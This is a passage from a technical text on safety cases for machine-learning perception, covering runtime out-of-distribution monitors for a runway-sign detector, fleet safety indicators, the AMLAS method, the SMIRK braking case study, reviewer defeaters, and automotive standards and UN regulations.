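Waiting for several flags before raising an alarm can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose the system raises an alarm only when the monitor flags at least 6 of 12 consecutive images, and one approach in 1,000 is outside the domain throughout. If flags are independent, a false alarm occurs on about one normal approach in 90,000, and 99% of alarms are correct. But wrong flags tend to cluster. If they all come from the 5% of approaches that pass a newly painted hangar, the monitor flags every image on those approaches,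 and again only 2% of alarms are correct.

Waiting for twelve images takes 1.2 seconds, which is all the time the function has to detect the sign. Rain usually lasts long enough for the monitor to recognise it before the aircraft reaches a sign, but low sun may appear as the aircraft turns a corner. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for monitoring over different time spans, to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot.

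The fallback must also be safe. Bloomfield and colleagues list four options: correcting the vehicle's course, continuing at reduced speed or capability, halting, and aborting the task. With pilots on board, the sign detector can withdraw the alert and tell the crew. Pai's limit is set by the hazard of losing the alert without the crew knowing, so a withdrawal they notice is a different and milder failure. If the crew have learned from false alarms to disregard the message, however, the withdrawal becomes the original hazard again.

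Dmitriev and colleagues assign the lowest applicable assurance level, D, to a runway-sign classifier that assists a pilot, but level B or A to one that supports fully autonomous taxiing. Without a pilot, the obvious fallback is to stop, but an aircraft that stops on a runway because of a false alarm is in more danger than one that keeps crossing. Attackers could also trigger the fallback deliberately, which Bloomfield and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack.

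### Whether monitors find the failures

A network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues measured the difference between unfamiliarity and error on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in their runway detector's training data. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one.

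They combined three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the domain. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values or amount of edges. The third compared features near the network's output with those of correct detections. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, and the other columns are shares of all images.

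| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The combination nearly halves the remaining errors, but mostly by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced them to 12.0%. On accepted images, the detector is wrong almost as often as it was without a monitor. The domain monitor should reject an image from outside the domain even if the network happens to get it right, so this result is not a criticism of that monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many images the network gets right are not ready for safety-critical use.

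They also tested artificially degraded images. In heavy fog, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs missed the network's errors on only 1.2% of images, but it rejected 95% of the images, most of which the network had processed correctly. With a medium-strength frosted blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. A developer therefore has to test a monitor on every kind of disturbance it should detect.

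*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a general object detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose image network, and it learned from images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. On ordinary photographs, it achieved an area under the curve of 92.9%, while three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs achieved 52.5% to 54.3%, little better than guessing. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

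The advantage shrank under distribution shift. On six collections of drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other unusual images, the average share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results support that figure only for ordinary ones. This kind of monitor also needs many examples of failures, but a good sign detector produces few.

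A monitor that predicts failures may do little to reduce the testing needed for the function. Suppose the function misses one sign in 1,000 and a monitor warns of 80% of those misses. Only one sign in 5,000 then passes without an alert or a warning. But supporting the 80% figure at 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch 14 misses out of 14. Collecting 14 misses takes about 14,000 approaches, compared with 15,000 to test the original limit directly.

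### Field indicators and withdrawal

Monitors deal with one approach at a time, while slower changes appear only in records from the whole fleet. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each one attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, and a measurement beyond the threshold counts as evidence against that claim. For the sign detector, they might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

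| Indicator | Claim | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches in rain, past year | The operational profile matches use | Outside the range in the safety case | Recalculate the failure rate |
| Monitor alarms at each airport, past week | Inputs resemble the test data | Twice the usual rate | Inspect images from that airport |
| Signs on the map that the function did not confirm, past 5,000 approaches | The function misses at most one sign in 5,000 | Four | Withdraw the alert |
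| Aircraft in a restricted area without an alert | The remaining risk is acceptable | One | Withdraw the alert and investigate |

Monitor alarms are a *leading* indicator because they can become more frequent before anything goes wrong. An aircraft in a restricted area is a *lagging* indicator because it means harm or a near miss has already happened. A safety case needs both, because leading indicators may have little connection with accidents, and lagging indicators come too late and too rarely to be enough alone.

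The threshold of four missed signs a month is a compromise between catching a bad function quickly and withdrawing an acceptable one. If the fleet makes 5,000 approaches a month and misses are independent, a function exactly at its limit misses one sign a month on average and reaches four in about one month in 53. A function five times worse reaches four in nearly three-quarters of months. A threshold of two would catch the worse function sooner, but it would also withdraw a function exactly at its limit in about one month in four. The count must come from the map rather than from crew reports, because pilots who have seen the sign may not notice that the alert was missing.

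### Evidence after an update

The usual response to a bad indicator reading is to collect images of the new condition and retrain. Retraining only on images the monitor flagged would leave out the failures it missed, so the team should also label a random sample. The 2025 paper on out-of-distribution detection notes that the monitor and the safety case may also need revision. A monitor fitted to the old training data could keep flagging conditions that the retrained model handles well.

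The evidence that the team has to replace depends on the change:

- **Retrained network.** The requirement and the domain still apply, but the error rates, robustness results and tests on the aircraft's computer do not.
- **New camera or lens.** The old recordings no longer show what the aircraft will see. The team has to record new approaches, or convert the old ones and show that the conversion is accurate.
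- **New computer, same network.** The training data argument survives. The team repeats the replay and the timing tests.
- **New airport.** The team holds a site trial and recalculates the failure rate with the new profile. If the function passes, it may not need retraining.

A replacement network can miss fewer images overall and still miss some that the old network recognized. Suppose the old network missed 8% of images and the new one misses 7%. The new network may recognize 4% that the old one missed but miss another 3% that the old one recognized, and that 3% may all show the same sign. The team should replay recorded approaches to signs through both versions and examine every sign that only the old version confirmed.

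Bloomfield and colleagues recommend regression tests of this kind, an analysis of what the change affects, and a staged roll-out. A roll-out to a few aircraft limits the harm from a bad update but produces evidence slowly. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that keeping the old version can be the riskier choice if it has a critical flaw, so the case for an update has to compare both risks. (Regulators have their own rules on which changes need approval.)

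### Updating confidence while the function runs

Safety cases usually record confidence at release and revise it only at the next review. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose to update it continuously from safety performance indicators. They attach an "opinion" to each claim, consisting of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations,

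$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The update has three steps:

1. Count the frames that satisfy and violate the indicator in a window of ten, and turn the counts into an opinion.
2. Merge this opinion with the existing one, as if adding up the observations. Uncertainty falls.
3. If the window contained violations, move part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from that window.

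They demonstrated the method on a simulated car that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They added some uncertainty because they did not know how good the data were. In service, a frame violated the indicator if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, and it rose in a scenario without violations. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained.

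The penalty is deliberately severe. With the original counts, without the added uncertainty, adding up the observations after a window with two violations would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Step 3 instead moves a fraction of the belief equal to the window's disbelief, 2/12, which lowers the belief to 0.80. Returning to 0.95 then takes about 760 windows without a violation. This suits an alarm, but the resulting number is not the probability that the claim is true, and Herd and colleagues describe their rule as explicitly non-Bayesian.

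The simulation shows that the rule reacts as intended, but it does not test whether low belief predicts accidents. The indicator's threshold also has to match the claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, so belief would keep rising even though the claim rested on a 4% miss rate. The method treats successive windows as independent, which Herd and colleagues plan to change, and it relies on the simulator for the true positions of the cones. A real car has no such source, although the sign detector could use the airport map.

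Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use ordinary probability. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing, and that could leave the runway if markings are faded or hidden. They use counts from operation to update the estimated probabilities by Bayes' rule, then use the new values to update the risk for the whole system. Herd and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. For the sign detector, the Bayesian estimate is the one to compare with the limit of one missed sign in 5,000, while a sharp fall in belief is a reason to look at the recordings.

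## Assembling and reviewing the argument

Different people usually produce the requirement, the description of use, the data, the test results and the monitoring plan. The safety case can fail even if each of them does good work, because their answers rely on one another.

If the requirement is only that the detector "shall detect signs in time", nobody can decide whether the training data are complete, because it is unclear whether the detector must detect a sign half hidden behind a fuel truck. The data team can collect 50 approaches for every pair of conditions on its list and still not know whether it has listed the right conditions.

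The test result, in turn, depends on the operational profile. Suppose the function completed 15,000 approaches without a miss, and one approach in ten was in rain. If new routes then double the share of approaches in rain, the count is still correct, but it no longer supports the limit of one missed sign in 5,000. If the team stored the results separately for each group of conditions, it can at least see which groups now need more test approaches.

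Replacing a 60-degree camera lens with a 90-degree one reopens all four questions. A sign now reaches its old size of 20 pixels only when the aircraft is 49 m away. At 30 knots the aircraft needs 66 m just for the pilot to react and the brakes to work, so the requirement no longer fits the equipment. If the network still needs 20 pixels, the top taxiing speed has to fall to about 19 knots, which changes the operational design domain and the operational profile. The training images were taken through the old lens, the attack tests apply to images that the camera no longer produces, and the runtime monitor may flag every image as unfamiliar.

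Each item of evidence needs a version number and a list of the claims that cite it. When an item changes, the team reopens those claims, then the claims that rely on them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that sets an order for the work and supplies a GSN template for each stage, with gaps for the details of the particular system.

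| Stage | Main products | What the argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and environment; safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies those requirements in that environment |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; results of validating them | They keep the intent of the allocated requirements |
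| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the development process suit the requirements |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and any formal proofs; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on data that the developers never used |
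| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration test results | The requirements still hold in the complete system, and someone deals with broken assumptions |

The top claim comes from stage 1. It splits into an argument about development, which starts with the stage 2 template, and an argument about deployment, which uses the stage 6 template. In stage 2, the team argues that the model's requirements validly translate the allocated ones and that the model meets them. A copy of the stage 5 template then supports each performance or robustness requirement.

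The templates for data and learning connect to the main argument through its context. The stage 2 diagram shows the data and the model as context, and a mark called an assurance claim point links each of them to a separate argument for trusting it. A reviewer who follows only the main line, from the top claim down to the test results, can miss the data argument.

The whole argument depends on an assumption, written beside the top claim, that the system's safety engineers allocated the right requirements to the component. AMLAS does not support this assumption, so the safety case for the whole system has to support it.

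For the sign detector, a developer would also have to document the operational profile and the potential attackers, because AMLAS has no template for either. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Such data are good for finding failures, but a failure rate measured on them needs reweighting by the operational profile.

Several teams have applied the method. For the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, the first two stages were the hardest. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments count as unsafe before they could say how the model might contribute to one. Another team produced a full argument for a wildfire alert system, built around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. A third team had to return to the hazard analysis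 behind stage 1 after deploying a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, because the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map, which was a new hazard.

From these applications, Paterson and colleagues conclude that safety has to be assured for the whole system, and that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance for the system around the model. They leave three questions open: how to define precise metrics for the requirements, how to justify the four data properties in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The second question matters because the stage 3 template is built on those four properties, so a team can complete it without showing, for example, that a better-balanced data set improves safety.

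### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS, independently of its developers, to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They published SMIRK's code, its data and a safety case for its learned component, which makes their work unusually easy to check.

A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then determines whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network, the runtime monitor, checks whether the object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, for example that a pedestrian must be on the ground. The monitor is needed because braking for something harmless can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

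The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a country road by day in clear weather, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents, data sets and other items.

The data come from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The simulator offered eight human figures, of which three were used in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data. The independent engineers therefore tested the network on figures that appeared in neither of the other sets, which is a sound way to prevent leakage. But the 208,884 verification images show only one businesswoman, one child and one male construction worker, so they provide little evidence about how the network would perform on other people.

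The table gives the results on the verification data, with the limits as the requirements state them.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

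Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the monitor meets every requirement. As written, though, neither version does. The network alone makes too many false detections, and with the monitor too many sequences contain repeated misses. The team compared the 2.3% with a limit of 3%, while the requirement itself demands that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses. One of the two numbers may be a slip, but a reviewer can't approve the claim until someone says which. (The false detections are less serious than they look. About half of the network's 330 were badly fitting boxes around children, for whom braking would be right.)

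In the published counts, the monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close images, or roughly 29,000. His miss rate at close range would then be about 9%, above the limit of 7%, although the average over the three figures is 3.2%. The system is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The monitor's training images showed a man in casual clothes, a man in a suit and a woman in business casual, so it probably rejected the construction worker because his work clothes differed from these.

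The rejections may matter more than the miss rate suggests. Once the monitor rejects an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly whatever later images show, so wrongly rejecting a person once can prevent the car from braking for them.

The paper examines children, the most troublesome group, and reports some other weaknesses. With the monitor on, the system missed 226 (22%) of the 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the image. The monitor is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

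The team also tested the complete system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, the car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. The team then repeated all 25 scenarios with small random changes, and the car again braked every time. These 50 runs don't support a failure rate, because the team chose the scenarios to cover pairs of conditions rather than sampling encounters at random. If the sample had been random, the upper 95% limit on the rate of failures to brake would be 5.8%.

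Borg and colleagues list further limitations:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the network has hardly met anything that is not a pedestrian.
- All pedestrians give the same radar signal, and all shapes share a simpler one. More realistic signals might have changed the results.
- The standard that the team followed excludes deliberate attacks, so the case doesn't cover them.
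- The industrial partners feared liability, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what.

The last of these would be serious in a real safety case, where someone has to put their name to each remaining risk.

### Reviewing a claim through its defeaters

The claim for SMIRK was that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and the evidence was an average miss rate of 3.2%. A reviewer who asks what could still make the claim false will soon think of pedestrians whom the system misses more often, and can check this in a few minutes with the published counts.

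For each claim in a safety case, the reviewer can go through five steps.

1. *List the defeaters before opening the evidence.* The reviewer writes down what would make the claim false and what would make the evidence irrelevant. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for missing hazards, personal bias and gaps in test coverage. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.
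2. *Compare lists.* Two reviewers work separately. If one lists 12 defeaters, the other lists 10 and 6 appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four are probably still missing. Borg and colleagues used this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how much work remained after inspecting their documents. Reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.
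3. *Ask whether the evidence would look different if the defeater were true.* A sign detector that relied on the blue taxiway lights would still score well on images from the same airports, but not in the test with the signs erased.
4. *Record the outcome.* The record states whether the developer answered the defeater, narrowed the claim or left the doubt open. If someone accepts an open doubt, the record gives that person's name, the reason and the event that would reopen the matter.
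5. *Follow the dependencies.* If the developer narrows a claim, every claim that cites it needs another look.

For SMIRK, the defeater succeeds. The developer could retrain the monitor on more kinds of clothing or exclude road workers from the domain. Excluding them would be hard to defend, because road workers are among the people a car is most likely to find standing in the road, and the car has no other way to recognise them.

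### The review table for the sign detector

The table sets out the sign detector's case in the same way, with invented conditions for refusing approval. The reviewer and the developer should agree on these conditions before the results arrive.

| Question | Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Refuse approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the requirement well defined? | If the function misses at most one sign in 5,000 approaches, the risk stays within the limit for a "minor" failure | Fault tree; derivation of the 12-image rule; pilots' review of the assumptions | The rating relies on the pilots seeing the sign, but rain at night can hide it from them and the camera together | Nobody has set a separate limit for conditions that affect both |
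| Do the data stand for the intended function? | The training data cover every pair of conditions that can occur in service, and the network responds to the signs themselves | Approaches counted for each pair; labels checked against the airport map; miss rates for each group on unseen approaches | The network recognises something that stands near the signs at the twelve airports | It still reports a sign in more than 1% of images from which testers have erased the sign |
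| Are adversarial examples dealt with? | A team with the complete network and 30 working days, covering at most a tenth of a sign, cannot make the function miss it on more than 5% of approaches | Report of the attack; 59 varied approaches without a miss; daily inspection of signs | Another team would have found a better sticker | The attackers did not know how the network's defences work, or nobody is responsible for the claim |
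| Does operation match what training assumed? | Under every plausible profile, the function misses at most one sign in 5,000, and the crew can tell when conditions are outside the domain | 15,000 approaches without a miss on the aircraft's own computer; weather and flight records; trials at each airport; counts of unconfirmed signs | The approaches cluster on a few days and include hardly any wet nights | Fewer than 300 approaches were on wet nights, or nobody compares the alerts with the airport map in service |

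Strong evidence in one row cannot make up for a refusal in another. Even 100,000 approaches without a miss would not show what happens when someone tampers with a sign. The conditions are minimum standards, so a developer who meets them all can still fail on a defeater that the table does not list. For example, 300 wet-night approaches without a miss support only an upper limit of 1% on the wet-night miss rate, and the reviewer has to record who accepts that limit.

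### How evidence adds up to confidence

Meeting every condition in the table doesn't prove the top claim. Burton describes the remaining step with a causal model, in which gaps in the data or a change in the environment lead to insufficiencies in the network. Certain inputs then trigger errors, and an error becomes a dangerous failure if nothing downstream catches it.

Evidence can apply at different points of this chain, and Burton sorts it into four categories. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate. The second covers properties of the network that lead to failures, such as errors that cluster or sensitivity to small changes. The third is the share of errors that measures in operation catch, and the fourth is what the developers did to prevent insufficiencies, for example by choosing better data. The first three combine as follows:

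$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\big(E_k \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k \ge DC_k\big)\;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

For each property $k$, $E_k$ is the test result and $VT_k$ is its target. Measures in operation catch a share $OT_k$ of the related errors and need to catch a share $DC_k$. On the right, $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $AC$ is again the acceptance criterion. The arrow marks an inductive step, so the left side makes the right side plausible but does not prove it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

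They can do so by showing that each property they measure is connected to dangerous failures. For the sign detector, the correlation between misses on the same approach is clearly connected, because a small rise in it multiplies the number of unconfirmed signs. The share of the network's internal units that the tests activate has no such connection, so raising it from 80% to 95% adds little support for the safety claim. Burton sees this as a general problem. Safety engineers have not defined in detail what evidence their arguments need, while machine-learning researchers improve individual metrics without showing that failures become rarer.

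Some people want to express the remaining doubt as a number. Suppose the top claim depends on five sub-claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If nothing is known about how the doubts are related, that confidence can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Several claims about the sign detector use the same recordings, so the doubts are related, but nobody has measured how closely.

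Expressing doubt as a number can still reveal a problem that a verbal judgement would miss. A reviewer who is 99% sure that the test recordings resemble real operation might well call them "adequate". But if the function would miss one sign in 20 were the recordings unrepresentative, the remaining 1% of doubt adds 5 expected misses per 10,000 approaches, which exceeds the limit of 2.

Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence as a research topic. In many cases they would work qualitatively, dealing with each defeater until reviewers judge that it is no longer a significant source of doubt. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed numerical methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that the methods can give implausible results and that their inventors mostly supported them with illustrative examples. A safety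 case should therefore use numbers for measurable quantities, such as a miss rate with its upper limit. For the rest, a regulator learns more from a list of open doubts than from an overall confidence figure such as 93%.

### Whether safety cases work

People who write safety cases usually want the system approved. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warned that this invites confirmation bias, because someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence.

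The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about thirty years. They had left around 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the safety case missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

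One way to counter bias in a safety case is to build the search for faults into the method. Bloomfield and colleagues base their templates on Assurance 2.0, which requires the author to justify each step of reasoning and record defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) along with the answers to them. Defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany could also challenge the templates at two workshops. These measures make bias easier to see, but an author can still list weak defeaters and omit a serious one.

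Another response is to have someone independent challenge the case. For SMIRK, engineers from a separate company led the verification, reviewers formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and the paper went through peer review. Yet the published case either compares the repeated misses with the wrong limit or states the wrong requirement. Independent review helps only if the reviewers try to refute the claims and have the detailed counts. To its credit, the SMIRK team published everything, so anyone can find these problems.

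The second criticism is that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. A direct trial is hardly possible, because accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft both with and without a safety case. Evidence for AMLAS is also limited. Paterson and colleagues cite published applications as some evidence that people can use the method, and expect their own case studies to give qualitative insights, but neither measures whether AMLAS makes a system safer. Approval by checklist is just as hard to test against accident rates, so the lack of evidence for safety cases is a weak reason to prefer checklists.

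A regulator could test how well reviewers find faults by planting 20 known faults in a safety case, such as a mismatched limit or a group with no test data, and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but the regulator could use it to decide how many reviewers a case needs.

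## What standards and regulators ask for in cars, aircraft and medical devices

Most documents that engineers cite in a safety case are voluntary. Unlike a law or regulation, a standard or official guidance document binds a manufacturer only when a law or contract refers to it. The difference is smaller in practice, because a manufacturer who ignores a well-known standard will have to explain why to the regulator, and to a court if there is an accident.

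The binding rules for cars are general, and the detail about machine learning is in voluntary standards. The detailed texts for aircraft are still drafts. US law on medical devices is further ahead in one respect, since it already lets a manufacturer agree with the regulator on future changes to a model.

### Voluntary standards for cars

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, which can cause harm even when nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer makes the known hazardous scenarios safer and searches for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which the developer must set and justify. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

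*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800:2024) extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for anyone to write detailed requirements that would keep the risk acceptably low, so the document offers principles for building a separate argument for each project. Its clauses run from deriving safety requirements through data, testing and safety analysis to monitoring, retraining and re-approval. The other two standards cover hazard analysis, so a developer who follows only this document will not learn how many missed signs are tolerable.

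"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. ISO already lists this first edition for revision, so a safety case should state which edition it follows.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists the topics that the safety case for an autonomous product must address. It requires an independent assessment but does not prescribe a design, a test or a level of safety. ISO 21448 helps a developer find where a function is insufficient, while UL 4600 is more useful for checking that the safety argument is complete.

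BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* gives guidance on complete driving systems at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must take over when the car signals, while at level 4 the car does not need a person to take over. The guidance exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published.

### The British worked example

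Hawkins (2025) shows how ISO/PAS 8800 works in practice by applying it to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also use. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the example as *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

| Step | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, limit false detections, place each sign within 1.2 m | Analysis of tolerable misses per 1,000 miles, the car's decision logic and its braking |
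| Model requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog, glare, unusual light, and with hidden or damaged signs | An argument that this score satisfies all three safety requirements |
| Data requirements | Images like those from the car's camera, UK signs only, boxes around whole signs, equal class sizes, every viable combination of conditions | About 52,000 German images in 43 classes, checks of random samples, synthetic images to fill gaps |
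| Verification | The model meets both model requirements on independent data | Test images from people outside the development team, and tests with increasing haze |

The order of the steps is sound, and each produces a document that the next can cite, but the details are weaker. The requirement on false detections is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, but the literal wording allows a false detection in 99 frames out of 100. Paterson and colleagues state the limit unambiguously as 1%.

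The data requirements are also harder to meet than they look. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the 52,000 images are split equally among the 43 classes, each class has about 1,200. Hawkins sets a fifth of those aside for internal testing, leaving fewer than 1,000. Even if each remaining stop-sign image showed a different combination, more than 700 combinations would be missing. Some combinations are not viable, but the example does not list which, and real images are mostly taken in ordinary weather. Synthetic images would therefore have to cover much of the requirement.

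Hawkins found too few images of heavy rain and added artificial images, using simple mathematical models to create fog and generative AI to create rain and glare. People then checked random samples for relevance and accuracy. This check can catch absurd images, but not images in which the rain is slightly too easy for the network to handle.

The camera evidence also leaves out where the camera sits on the vehicle, although a footnote counts this as part of "representative".

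Fog gets the most thorough test. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. But the model requirement covers "high" fog, and nothing connects 0.5 on that scale to high fog or to a visibility in metres. Hawkins also wants to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example has no results from drivers. One remedy he mentions is to let the system operate only up to a certain level of fog, which the car would then have to measure.

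The example covers a single pass through development and stops at verification, so it leaves out monitoring in service and attackers. Hawkins acknowledges that it does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. The example is a good model for organising the documents of a safety case, but a reviewer should not accept its evidence as sufficient for a real car.

### Whether automated cars now need a safety case by law

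On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts that share a technical core but differ in legal effect, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

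Both texts require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. They apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task, at level 3 and above, and not to driver assistance, so they would not have required a safety case for an emergency-braking system such as SMIRK.

The binding regulation is not yet in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

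The rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance limit. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, said in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

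This freedom suits a technology that changes quickly, but approval will depend heavily on who reviews the case. Since countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority. Common guidance might reduce the differences between authorities, but a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would describe its examples as neither exhaustive nor compulsory and have authorities judge each safety case on its own merits. In September 2026, the UK also pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

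GlobalAutoRegs summarises two other papers for the drafting group's October meeting that are relevant to the four questions. In one, Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. A car with such a system may have no separate sign detector, so engineers could not test a single component against a limit on missed signs.

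The European Commission presented indicators for monitoring cars in service, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. But the data come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash for reasons unrelated to following too closely.

The EU already has its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As adopted, they give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

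In July 2026 China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 systems, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. Its road-safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but comments are open until July 2027. As a signatory, the United States is expected to start considering the global template for its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a country that cannot adopt the template must explain why in writing.

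### Learning assurance for aircraft

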